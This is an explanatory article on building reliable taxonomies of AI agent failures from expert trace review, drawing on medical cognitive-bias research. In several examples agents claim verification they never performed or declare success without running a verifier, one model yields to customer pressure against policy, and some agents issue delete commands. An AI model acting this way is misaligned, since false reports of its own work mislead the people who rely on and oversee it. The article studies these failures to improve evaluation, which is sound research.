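# Building reliable taxonomies of AI reasoning failures from expert review

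## What a failure taxonomy is and what makes one reliable

A failure taxonomy is an organised set of named categories for the ways a system goes wrong. Researchers build taxonomies of AI failures by reading the records that AI systems leave as they work and deciding what kind of mistake each record contains. The practice has grown with AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by running code, searching the web or calling other software. An agent can go wrong at any step, but most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) report only whether the final result was correct.

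### What a score leaves out

A model that solves 75% of a benchmark's tasks may fail the rest at random or always in the same way, and its failures may be recoverable or catastrophic. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) points out that the score is the same in every case. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, separate two questions that an accuracy score combines: whether the model gave a gradable answer, and whether that answer was right. A model that reaches its output limit halfway through a sound derivation gets the same zero as one that finishes with a wrong number.

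Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer under a written company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on a strict measure that counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it five times out of five. Reading the logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often when the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the policy. It also showed that half of the benchmark's 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. Excluding those tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, so bad test design explained some of the agents' apparent failures.

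### One trace, three labels

A *trace* is the written record of an AI system's attempt at a task: its reasoning text, actions, tool results and final answer. Other researchers speak of transcripts, trajectories or logs, though *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that comes from using an AI system. A *failure* is an attempt that does not meet the task's stated goal. An *error* is a faulty step in a trace, whether or not it leads to a failure.

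Engineers made a similar distinction long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as a departure from correct service and an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. Many errors never become visible outside the system. The paper defines a *fault* as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which means someone has to decide what the cause was.

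In an invented trace, an agent receives a file and must report the average of 100 measurements. At step 2 it notes that the file has 120 rows, 20 of them duplicates. At step 5 it averages all 120. At step 7 it writes that it has checked the result, though the trace shows no check, and submits it. If the 100 measurements average 50 and the 20 repeated ones average 62, the agent reports 52, and the attempt is a failure. If the repeated ones also average 50, the agent reports 50, and a benchmark that looks only at the answer marks the attempt correct despite the error at step 5.

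A *reviewer* reads traces and assigns *labels*, which are the names of categories that apply to a trace or to a step in it. Three reviewers could give this trace three different, defensible labels. One might write *dropped a noted fact*, because the agent noted the duplicates at step 2 and ignored them at step 5. Another might write *failed to verify*, because the agent had no evidence for its claim at step 7 and counting the rows would have exposed the mistake. A third might write *premature closure*, a term from diagnostic medicine for settling on an answer before considering what could still disprove it.

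The choice of label matters because somebody will act on it. An engineer who reads *dropped a noted fact* may make the agent carry its notes into every later step. One who reads *failed to verify* may block the final answer until a check has run, which would not help if the check merely repeated the sum over the same 120 rows. One who reads *premature closure* may prompt the agent to look for reasons its answer might be wrong. Perhaps only one of these changes would have saved the attempt.

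A *taxonomy* is the organised set of labels with their definitions, and a *coding manual* gives reviewers rules and examples for applying each label. ("Coding" here means assigning labels, not programming.) Under a rule to label only the earliest error, reviewers would naturally choose *dropped a noted fact* for the duplicate-rows trace, while a rule allowing several labels would let them apply all three. When there are too many traces for people to read, evaluators often use a *judge model*, a language model that assigns labels in place of a reviewer.

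### Counting, comparing and repairing

Dubois and colleagues make defining the purpose of an analysis their first step, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that the purpose sets the burden of proof. Most people who want labels want to count failures of each kind, to compare models or to choose repairs, and a set of labels good enough for one of these purposes can be unfit for another.

A count can survive a fair number of wrong labels, provided somebody knows roughly how many are wrong and in which direction. Suppose that 100 traces out of 1,000 truly contain a dropped fact. Reviewers catch 80 of them, and wrongly apply the label to 5% of the other 900, which adds 45. They report 125 cases, or 12.5% where the truth is 10%. The general rule is:

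reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that receive the label (here 0.80), and specificity is the share of other traces that correctly don't receive it (0.95). An evaluator who has estimated both on a carefully checked sample can calculate the true rate from the reported rate, but this becomes guesswork when sensitivity is very low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judge models that monitor transaction agents, considers a judge that finds about a fifth of the defects. In its illustrative calculation, a reported rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%. An evaluator looking for a rare and serious event, such as a coding agent deleting a database, can check every alarm by hand, so false alarms do little harm and missed cases matter most.

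If the labels have the same sensitivity and specificity for each model, the rule above implies that the measured gap between models equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the figures in the example, that factor is 0.75, so a real difference of 10 points is measured as 7.5 points in the same direction. If the labels are more accurate for one model than for the other, the measured gap can have the wrong direction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judge models grade answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers, and their raw grades put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Those judges only labeled answers "correct" or "incorrect". With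 a label like *premature closure*, there is probably more room for differences in writing style to affect how a judge model or a person labels each model's answers.

Comparisons also depend on how many labels a trace may have. *BabelArena* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for agents, gives each of 1,600 failed traces one primary label. The most frequent subtype for GPT-5.6-Terra was a missing tool call, while Gemini-3.1-Pro had the largest share of reasoning errors, mainly ignored context and faulty inference. Using one label per trace makes the shares add up to 100%, but if reviewers filed the duplicate-rows trace under ignored context for one model and under poor checking for another, the two profiles would differ even though the models had done the same thing. The sample has 320 failures from each model, so the profiles show the mix of a model's failures but can't be used to compare how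 often models fail.

Repair is the most demanding use of a label, because the label has to be right about both the individual trace and the cause of the error. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) describes two cases in which a tool call keeps failing. In one, the agent retries without using the error message it gets back, and the remedy is a retry limit and better recovery logic. In the other, the agent's request is valid but the outside service has changed or is down, and the remedy is to monitor that service. The label "tool call failed" would be accurate enough for counting these cases, but it wouldn't help fix either of them. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) maps each of its four labels to a repair. The labels come from MAST, a list of 14 failure modes in multi-agent systems. A trace can carry several of them because each marks a place to intervene rather than a verdict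 on the whole task.

### Reliability, validity and usefulness

*Reliability* is how consistently independent reviewers give the same trace the same label. Researchers often measure it with *kappa*, which corrects for chance agreement; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Validity* is how accurately a label describes what went wrong. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, because if reviewers disagree, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. Agreement does not prove validity, though, since reviewers can share the same bias.

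Reviewers of the duplicate-rows trace could all agree on a label and still be wrong. Suppose the coding manual prescribes *premature closure* whenever an agent answers confidently with a warning still unresolved. Every reviewer will assign that label. But if the note from step 2 was no longer in the text the model could read by step 5, the agent failed because it had lost the fact, not because it settled too early.

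Something similar happened in Rodrigues (2026), *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. Teams of three agents planned trips, and one agent in each team had instructions naming the wrong destination. A judge model flagged every statement that contradicted the true details, and Rodrigues counted the flags as hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. When agents could read all their teammates' messages, the rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which looked like false beliefs spreading through the team. Three other judge models then relabelled the saved messages, separating each agent's own claims from those it attributed to others. In 49 of 50 messages from the misinformed agent's teammates, the wrong destination appeared only as another source's claim, and the rate showed no detectable increase when only agents' own claims were counted.

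The original label had been fairly reliable. When the new judges counted mere mentions of a wrong value, they agreed with the old judge at a kappa of 0.708 and again found a rise. But the label measured mentions, not whether errors spread, and Rodrigues withdrew the claim about spreading errors. Human reviewers have not yet checked the new labels, which all come from one experimental set-up, so the figures may not carry over to other systems. Still, judges elsewhere can also agree on labels that don't measure what they are meant to. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases, found that three judge models agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but followed a pattern of their own instead of the humans' judgment.

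A label can be applied consistently and correctly without being useful. Reviewers with an answer key will agree on which responses to label "wrong answer", and they will be right, but the label doesn't help an engineer predict or repair failures.

Medicine is a useful precedent because experts there have long named the causes of errors after the fact, and researchers have measured how well those experts agree. Physicians disagree a good deal about which biases caused a colleague's mistake.

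### Categories from theory and categories from traces

In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) looked at 73 published taxonomies from computing and business. The categories came from theory in 19 of them, from the study of cases in 27, and from little more than the researchers' intuition in 24. They advise choosing categories to suit the taxonomy's purpose, and they aim for useful taxonomies rather than correct ones.

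The most prominent theory-led example for language models is a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. It sorts published research along two axes, the type of reasoning and the type of failure. The types of reasoning are embodied (which depends on interaction with the physical world), informal (intuitive judgment) and formal (logic, mathematics and code). *Fundamental* failures stem from how the models are built and affect many tasks, *application-specific limitations* appear in particular domains, and *robustness* issues appear when small changes to a task change the result. The survey defines a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from "expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness".

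A reviewer would struggle to place the duplicate-rows trace in this grid. Averaging is formal reasoning, but losing track of a noted fact resembles the working-memory failures that the survey files under informal reasoning. The other axis is even harder to apply because it requires information that no single trace contains. To call the failure fundamental, the reviewer would have to know that it comes from the model's design. To call it a robustness issue, they would have to know that the agent succeeds when the file looks slightly different. The categories on this axis also overlap. Song and colleagues describe cognitive biases (systematic tendencies in judgment, such as clinging to a first impression) as fundamental failures that also appear as robustness problems, whereas Nickerson and colleagues require every object to have exactly one value on each axis. The survey is still useful as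 an overview of research on failures, their causes and proposed remedies, but it would be a poor manual for coding traces.

Taxonomies that start from traces are easier to apply, because each category began as a description of something in a trace. But they have no category for a failure that never occurred in the sample or that no reader noticed. For *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), two annotators read 50 randomly chosen traces from one coding agent and drew categories from what they found, a procedure known as open coding. They then refined the list on the full set and also recorded the step at which the decisive failure emerged. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), AI subagents wrote one sentence on the root cause of each failure, and the researchers reviewed clusters of those sentences and merged near-duplicates into 16 candidate categories.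 One of the sentences, "terminated declaring success without running the verifier", could almost describe step 7 of the duplicate-rows trace.

Li and colleagues used both routes, and their results suggest how much the starting material matters. They drew a first list of categories from 397 failure records in the research literature, then tested and extended it on 1,196 failures from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The records from the literature mostly concerned planning, reasoning and knowledge, while those from GitHub mostly concerned execution, tools and infrastructure. Li and colleagues caution that this contrast may reflect what tends to be reported and can be observed in each source, and need not mean that the failures occur at different rates. They also tried to classify 50 randomly sampled failures using MAST, which was developed from traces of multi-agent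 systems, and judged that 39 did not fit its categories.

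## Errors a reviewer can see and causes a reviewer must infer

In the duplicate-rows trace, a reviewer can see that the agent noted 20 duplicate rows at step 2 and averaged all 120 rows at step 5. Anyone can check this by reading the two steps, but the reviewer has to infer why it happened. One possible explanation is that the agent decided on a plain average as soon as it opened the file and did not change its mind when it found the duplicates, which a psychologist would call anchoring. The trace is consistent with this, but also with other explanations. The agent may have lost the note by step 5, run its code on the wrong copy of the file, or failed to realise that repeated rows can distort an average.

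More than twenty years of attempts to identify the causes of diagnostic mistakes in medicine suggest that reviewers can seldom determine those causes from a record. Explanations are still tempting because fixing an error requires acting on its cause.

### Croskerry's biases and the cognitive autopsy

In the early 2000s Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, began listing the cognitive biases that he believed caused wrong diagnoses. He called these biases "cognitive dispositions to respond". Relias Media's *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* lists dozens of such biases. Five of them recur in work on AI, and each combines something a trace could show with something a reviewer would have to infer.

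| Bias | Meaning in medicine | What a trace could show | What a reviewer would have to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Fixing on an early impression and failing to adjust it when later information arrives | The first and last answers match, despite contrary evidence in between | The early impression held the answer in place |
| Premature closure | Accepting a diagnosis before verifying it adequately | The answer comes before an available check | The agent regarded the question as settled |
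| Search satisficing | Calling off the search after finding one plausible explanation | No further searches after the first plausible finding | The finding was the reason for stopping |
| Availability | Judging a diagnosis more likely because it comes to mind easily | A common or recently seen answer to an uncommon problem | Ease of recall produced the answer |
| Confirmation bias | Looking for evidence that supports a diagnosis and neglecting evidence against it | The agent cites only supporting evidence | A preference for the answer guided the choice of evidence |

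The definitions of cognitive biases overlap. Stopping after the first plausible finding fits the definitions of both search satisficing and premature closure, and may fit that of anchoring. The definitions are also hard to apply to a single case. *Clarifying the muddle*, a 2026 proposal for a taxonomy of biases in medicine, defines cognitive biases as systematic deviations from optimal reasoning, and one case cannot show that a deviation is systematic.

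Croskerry and Campbell (2021), in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, applied such a list to 30 real cases from two emergency departments. In each case, the department's clinical chief had reviewed a serious diagnostic failure. For each "cognitive autopsy", the investigators collected details of the conditions at the time, asked staff what had contributed, and guided the physician in reflecting on their reasoning. They found 168 occurrences of 25 biases, or between five and six per case. Anchoring occurred in 16 cases, confirmation bias and premature closure in 10 each, search satisficing in 9 and availability in 7. They also recorded 28 instances of fatigue, time pressure and similar conditions, but only five definite gaps in knowledge.

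Croskerry and Campbell call all these biases "probable", because nobody has tangible proof that a bias occurred. They report no measure of agreement between assessors. All 30 cases had gone wrong, so the study cannot show how many biases the same method would find in cases the physician diagnosed correctly.

### Thirty-seven physicians and eight cases

In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) made that comparison. They surveyed 37 generalist physicians online, choosing members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine because they could be expected to know the subject. Each physician read eight ambiguous cases and picked from a list the biases present in the diagnostic workup. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half.

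The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an incorrect one. Depending on the bias, they reported it 73% to 125% more often after a bad outcome. Their agreement on which biases were present was barely better than chance, with kappa between 0.000 and 0.044 for individual biases.

These results show that well-informed readers given only a list of biases can't reliably name the bias behind a mistake from a written case. The biases may still be real, since a first impression may well have shaped the diagnosis in some of these cases without leaving anything in the write-up that would let 37 readers recognise it. The study also leaves open whether training, clearer cases and a detailed coding manual would have improved agreement.

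In an editorial on the study, Dhaliwal argued against the belief that a wrong diagnosis must come from a different kind of thinking than a correct one. *Why do we love to hate ourselves?* (2017), a published response, calls this belief "the hypothesis of special cause" and traces the objection to it back more than a century, to Ernst Mach. Suppose a physician who trusts first impressions is right nine times and wrong the tenth. A reviewer who writes "premature closure" only on the tenth case has merely recorded that the diagnosis was wrong, since the physician reasoned the same way in all ten cases.

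Croskerry and Campbell answer the charge of hindsight by distinguishing hindsight, which is learning from experience, from hindsight bias, which distorts the past. They argue that the distortion may be minimal when someone assesses the relevant information objectively and knowledgeably. But the physicians in the survey were knowledgeable, and the outcome still doubled their counts. A better defence of the autopsy is that its investigators interviewed the physicians involved and so had evidence that no chart contains. Even so, those physicians gave their accounts after learning that they had been wrong, and the clinical chiefs who evaluated the cases also taught the theory of biases.

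### Other routes to a cause

Replacing readers with a fixed rule removes disagreement between them. Crowley, Legowski and colleagues (2012), in *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, asked 71 pathologists, from first-year residents to recently qualified specialists, to diagnose skin diseases from digital slides. The participants entered each finding, hypothesis and diagnosis on screen, and software applied precise definitions of eight biases to the sequence of entries. The labels are perfectly reliable because the same entries always produce the same label. The software labelled a case as search satisficing if the participant entered a hypothesis, accepted it as the diagnosis without recording a finding in between, and closed the case with a wrong or incomplete answer.

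Validity is harder to establish. The rule would flag a pathologist who looked for more findings but did not enter them, as well as one who stopped looking. Most of the rules also count a bias only when the diagnosis is wrong. The software detected at least one bias in 51.2% of wrong diagnoses, but because the rules define biases this way, we can't conclude from that figure that biases caused the errors.

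For two biases, Crowley and colleagues could distinguish helpful from harmful uses of a shortcut. Participants who started from an early hypothesis reached a diagnosis consistent with their later findings about as often as an inconsistent one (medians of 5.26% and 5.88% of cases). When they went straight from one familiar feature to a diagnosis, they were right almost four times as often as they were wrong. Seeing a reasoner take either shortcut is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, which supports the objection to special causes.

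Researchers can also create the conditions for a bias themselves, so they know the conditions were present. Mamede and colleagues (2010) did this for availability bias. Internal medicine residents first worked through a set of cases and then diagnosed new ones, some of which resembled the earlier cases but had a different cause. If recent exposure brings a disease to mind too readily, residents should make more mistakes on the look-alikes. Crowley and colleagues report that second-year residents showed the bias significantly more than first-year residents. The evidence is a difference in error rates, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a case. However, this difference describes only the group. Some residents would have made the same mistake without seeing the earlier cases, and the experiment doesn't show which ones.

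Geoffrey Norman, a co-author of the 37-physician survey, and other colleagues have argued that many errors blamed on biases come from missing knowledge. A physician who doesn't know the less typical signs of a disease has no reason to keep looking for it, and the record will resemble premature closure. Crowley and colleagues were worried about this confusion, so they gave participants 20 minutes with study material before each set of cases. Participants still got only 37% of diagnoses right, so some of the supposed biases may have been gaps in knowledge.

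Croskerry and Campbell found five knowledge gaps in the cognitive autopsies, which seems to be evidence against Norman's argument, but the number depends on their definition of a gap. They counted one when the physician lacked the relevant knowledge, but not when the physician knew a disease in detail and did not think of it. They acknowledge that other researchers also treat a failure to apply knowledge correctly as a knowledge problem. Under that definition, the same 30 cases could produce a very different count.

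Schiff and colleagues largely avoided the dispute. Their Diagnostic Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) taxonomy records the stage at which a diagnosis went wrong: access to care, the patient's history, the physical examination, tests, assessment, referral or follow-up. A reviewer can often tell the stage from the chart, for instance when a laboratory reported an abnormal result and nobody acted on it. Assessment errors still require judgment, because they include failing to consider the right diagnosis, but the reviewer does not have to say why the physician failed to consider it. A hospital can sometimes fix a problem without knowing the reason, for instance by introducing reminders when it finds many errors in follow-up.

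A reviewer of AI traces can do the same by recording where an attempt went wrong. In the duplicate-rows trace, the error lies between inspecting the file and calculating the average. This location is less informative than a correct explanation would be, but two reviewers have a good chance of agreeing on it.

### Bias labels in OncoRounds

Researchers have nevertheless begun to apply Croskerry's biases to language models. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on OncoRounds, a benchmark of 20 invented cases involving blood cancers and related disorders. Each case has three rounds, in which the model requests information one item at a time and then commits to a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

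Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read the reasoning of the 17 models for which it was fully available and mark errors, using categories adapted from Croskerry. Claude made 93 error annotations across 1,008 evaluations, each covering one model's work on one round of a case. The most common errors were search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring. The researchers conclude that models fail through the same biases as novice clinicians.

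Neither the paper nor its supplement reports any agreement figure for these labels. The paper's kappa of 0.804 is for a different judge and task, and measures how well a panel of five GPT-5 Mini instances matched one hematologist in grading diagnoses and treatment plans as correct, partially correct or incorrect. One author checked a random sample of 50 reasoning evaluations. Only 8.8% of all reasoning evaluations had an error label, so the sample would contain about four. That is too few to establish whether the labels are right, let alone whether anchoring can be distinguished from premature closure.

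The paper also changes how it groups the labels. The methods section lists search satisficing and premature closure as cognitive biases. The results section reports them as the two most common errors but anchoring as the most frequent cognitive bias, which makes sense only if the first two belong to the separate group of "process errors".

The supplement contains 26 excerpts with error labels. They show what the judge accepted as evidence, but not how common any problem is, because a program selected them partly for severity and for the quality of the judge's explanations. In Case 7, a 70-year-old man has a dark nodule on his ankle. The reference diagnosis for the first round is a relapsed blood cancer, but three models favoured Kaposi sarcoma, a different cancer. The judge labelled Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning as anchoring, Claude Opus 4.6's as premature closure and Kimi K2 Thinking's as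 availability bias, yet all three explanations describe the model as anchoring on Kaposi sarcoma. The models reasoned somewhat differently, but the explanation for the availability label doesn't mention how easily the diagnosis came to mind.

Braitsch and colleagues intended the judge to assess each error against what the model knew at the time, but several of the judge's explanations rely on the reference diagnosis instead. In one, the judge objects that the man's drugs were protective treatment after a transplant for lymphoma, although the benchmark doesn't reveal the detailed treatment history until the third round.

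In another excerpt, from Case 9, the label probably points to the wrong repair. The judge gave MiniMax M2.5 the label *search satisficing* because the model had identified myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and had supposedly stopped looking for a second disease. But the judge also noted in evaluating that round that problems with the benchmark's interface prevented the model from retrieving the bone marrow and genetic results. In the quoted reasoning, the model was still considering a request for the bone marrow results. A label such as *requested result not delivered* would have directed an engineer to the interface.

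The claim about novices has little behind it. No clinicians, whether novices or experts, worked through the OncoRounds cases. Nor do studies of physicians show that these biases are a mark of inexperience:

- Among the pathologists studied by Crowley and colleagues, search satisficing became more common with training, rising from a median of 13.8% of cases among first- and second-year residents to 30.0% among the most senior group. The frequency of the other biases did not differ significantly by level of training.
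- In the experiment by Mamede and colleagues, the more senior residents were more prone to availability bias.
- An earlier study by Heller and colleagues points the other way, with first-year residents the most likely to satisfice.
- The cognitive autopsies found anchoring in more than half of a set of cases handled by emergency physicians.

Braitsch and colleagues also see anchoring in how diagnoses developed. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were not fully correct, 65.6% were still not fully correct in the third round. But this analysis recorded only whether each diagnosis was correct, so it can't distinguish a model that kept its first diagnosis from one that changed it and was still wrong. The third round also had a stricter standard, which required details such as the genetic subtype and risk class. In Case 3, models properly revised their diagnosis from a bone marrow disorder to acute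 leukemia but received only partial credit because they left out part of the classification, which is a lack of specificity rather than anchoring.

The study's more convincing result, which does not depend on bias labels, is that models obtained 56.8% of the available information in the first round but only 25.7% in the third, and models that obtained more of it had higher overall accuracy (a correlation of 0.69). A reviewer can verify an error such as *left an available genetic test unrequested* in the log. But the team excluded incomplete workups and missed findings from the error annotations because other parts of the benchmark already captured them. The annotations therefore lacked the categories that reviewers could most easily have checked.

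### Sorting 46 wrong examination answers

Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, did measure agreement between reviewers. They gave GPT-5.2 a sample paper of 193 multiple-choice questions from a British examination for physicians. The model answered every question three times in a fast mode and three times in a mode with longer reasoning, and 46 of its 1,158 answers were wrong. Two reviewers, who did not know which mode had produced an answer, compared the model's explanation with the official one and located where the two first diverged. Each reviewer then chose one of 15 labels, ten for biases and five for types of hallucination. The list drew partly on a review of biases in physicians by Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016), *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*. The reviewers' kappa was 0.782.

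That is far above the 0.000 to 0.044 in the physician survey, but the tasks were very different. The survey's participants judged whether each bias was present in ambiguous cases. The examination reviewers knew every answer was wrong, could see the correct reasoning, had a definition and an example for every category, and had to choose exactly one label.

Some of their labels also described visible errors. The most common, applied to 12 of the 46 answers, was "input-conflicting hallucination", where the response contradicts or misreads the question. A reviewer can check this by comparing the response with the question. The paper reports no separate agreement figure for the biases, so the visible categories may account for much of the overall kappa.

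Repetition probably raised the kappa too. The 46 wrong answers came from at most 20 different questions. All three cases of premature closure, for example, were wrong answers to the same question in the same mode. Reviewers who agree about one such answer are likely to agree about the other two, so the kappa is based on fewer independent judgments than it appears to be.

The study defines availability bias as overestimating a diagnosis because it is familiar or likely to be over-represented in the model's training data. The reviewers could not inspect that data, so even perfect agreement on this label would not establish the cause. Diyasena and colleagues cautiously call the errors "cognitive bias-like" and warn that a model's visible explanation may not reflect its internal deliberation. They examined only wrong answers and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the correct ones came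 from sound reasoning.

### Putting the cause into the prompt

Testing for a bias is much easier in a language model than in a physician, because an experimenter can ask the model the same question twice and change only one sentence. In BiasMedQA, Schmidgall and colleagues added cues to medical examination questions, such as a remark that a recent patient with similar symptoms had a particular disease. Diyasena and colleagues, summarising this and related work, report that models' accuracy can fall when a question contains such a cue. Wang and Redelmeier found human-like biases in models' medical recommendations, sometimes larger than those of clinicians. In a later experiment, they warned models about biases beforehand, which made the responses longer and more reflective but reduced the bias only slightly.

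These experiments provide evidence of a cause that no reading of the traces can match. They also show why it is risky to attribute an individual error to a bias, even when the bias is real. Suppose that a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong without a misleading cue and 30 wrong with it. If the cue never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the share of errors that it caused is:

(error rate with cue − error rate without cue) ÷ error rate with cue = (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ 0.30 = 1/3

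A reviewer who sees the cue and the wrong answer in each of the 30 traces might reasonably label them all as biased, but would be wrong about 20 of them.

A planted cue shows that a model is susceptible to a bias, but not that the bias explains the model's failures in ordinary use. Croskerry and Campbell make a similar complaint about research on physicians. They cite a review in which 77% of 213 studies of biases and mental shortcuts in medicine used hypothetical cases, which they argue remove the context in which physicians work. To avoid this problem, they went back to real cases and interviewed the people involved. With an AI agent, an evaluator can go back to a real trace and run it again.

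### When a cause can be a label

A workable rule is to label what the trace shows, and to use a cause as a label only after an experiment has tested it. The evaluator changes the supposed cause, keeps the rest of the attempt the same, and checks whether the error becomes more or less frequent. Untested causes belong in a separate field for hypotheses, and they stay there if nobody can run the test, perhaps because the model is no longer available.

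For the duplicate-rows trace, the label would be *noted fact not used*, with steps 2 and 5 as the evidence. This label is slightly more cautious than *dropped a noted fact*, which suggests that the agent lost the information. It applies whether the agent reports 52 or 50, since the steps are the same in both versions. A reviewer who writes *premature closure* for the first version and nothing for the second is responding to the outcome.

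Anchoring would go in the hypothesis field. Suppose that at step 1, before it had read the file, the agent wrote that it would average the whole column. An evaluator could restart the agent from just before step 5, with 20 runs under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Runs that average all 120 rows (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Trace unchanged | 15 of 20 |
| Plan from step 1 removed | 14 of 20 |
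| Note about duplicates repeated just before step 5 | 3 of 20 |

Repeated runs are necessary because a model can act differently each time it starts from the same text. If the agent had anchored on its plan, removing the plan should have made the error much rarer, but it barely did. Repeating the note did make the error much rarer, which suggests that the agent had lost track of the note. That result alone would be ambiguous, because a reminder could also help an agent that was anchored, so the runs without the plan are needed to test for anchoring. If those runs had produced 3 errors and an equally long deletion elsewhere in the trace had made no difference, the evaluator could reasonably have labeled this trace *anchoring*.

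An evaluator with a thousand traces can't run this test on all of them. They could test a random sample of the traces labelled *noted fact not used* and report how often removing an early plan prevented the error. That would estimate how much anchoring contributes to the category, and each trace would keep the label that a second reviewer could check. *Premature closure* needs the same kind of test. Until that is done, the label for step 7 is *claimed a check it did not perform*.

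## Choosing the traces and what reviewers may know

An evaluator with 10,000 traces and time to read 200 has to decide which 200 to read, who should read them, and what the readers may know about how each attempt ended. Poor choices can make even well-defined labels misleading. For instance, an evaluator who looks for *noted fact not used* only in failed attempts won't learn how often agents ignore a noted fact and still succeed.

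### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every trace has the same chance of selection, so the share of sampled traces with a given label estimates that label's share in the whole collection. The method works badly for rare events. If an agent issued a delete command in 2% of the 10,000 traces, a random sample of 200 will contain about four such traces.

The evaluator can instead divide the collection into groups, or strata, by task, model and length, and draw from each separately. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, did something similar when they audited agents that operate websites and desktop software. For the web benchmarks, they shuffled the traces within each combination of benchmark and agent, then drew from the combinations in turn until they had filled a quota for each benchmark. They calibrated the coding manual on eight of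 their 158 traces and left those eight out of the results. Counting them could have made the manual look clearer than it was, because its rules had been shaped partly by those traces.

Length matters because long traces often come from harder tasks. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran debates in which several language models answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own, usually for at most five rounds. When the models agreed after one round, their answer was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer debates. An evaluator who compared short successes with long failures would partly be comparing easy questions with hard ones.

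Strata also let the evaluator read more of the rare, serious cases than chance would supply. Suppose reviewers read 100 of the 200 traces with a delete command and 100 of the other 9,800. They assign *claimed a check it did not perform* to 30 of the deletion traces and 5 of the others. The raw share is 35 out of 200, or 17.5%, which is far too high for the collection as a whole because deletion traces make up half the sample and only 2% of the collection. To correct for this, the evaluator weights each stratum by its true size:

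estimated rate = (0.02 × 30%) + (0.98 × 5%) = 5.5%

The correction makes the estimate of the overall rate somewhat less precise, with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points against 1.6 for a simple random sample of 200, but the evaluator now knows something about deletions. Medical reviews use such samples too. *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer* draws on a Norwegian review designed to take 150 cancers from each of 16 screening centres, which over-represents the smaller centres.

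The number of traces needed depends on how rare the labels are. The chance that a random sample of *n* traces contains at least one example of a label with prevalence *p* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a label that applies to 1% of traces, the chance is 39% with 50 traces and 95% with 300. Pitre and colleagues tested this on their taxonomy by drawing repeated samples from 3,211 failed debates. Samples of 50 debates contained every broad category but only 80.8% of the finest labels, while samples of 500 contained 95.4%. Their rarest label, sycophancy, applied to one debate in the entire set, which is too few to estimate a rate or compare models.

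### Matching the reviewer to the judgment

A trace can call for several kinds of expertise. Anyone trained to read logs can see that an agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen stayed the same, as one did in the traces that Dong and colleagues audited. Judging whether a treatment plan was reasonable given what the model knew at the time requires a clinician. But the clinician may not notice that the software never delivered a test result, which was the problem in one OncoRounds case. An evaluator can therefore assign experts to particular labels, with a clinician judging medical inferences and an engineer judging tool errors in the same trace.

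Judging whether the finished work is good enough also requires criteria. Dong and colleagues want members of the relevant profession to write them, because almost no benchmark tests whether the profession would accept the result.

Reviewers should have no stake in the findings. A developer may prefer to blame the benchmark for an agent's failures, and the benchmark's author may prefer to blame the agent. To learn whether radiologists in a Norwegian screening trial had overlooked cancers, Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, gave the images to five breast radiologists from outside the trial. All five had read screening mammograms for at least ten years, but they still disagreed. Of 91 examinations from women whose cancer was found at the next screening round, one radiologist scored 16 as something other than negative and another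 scored 45. With only one reviewer, the results would have depended heavily on that person's threshold for suspicion.

### Removing faulty tasks and wrong scores

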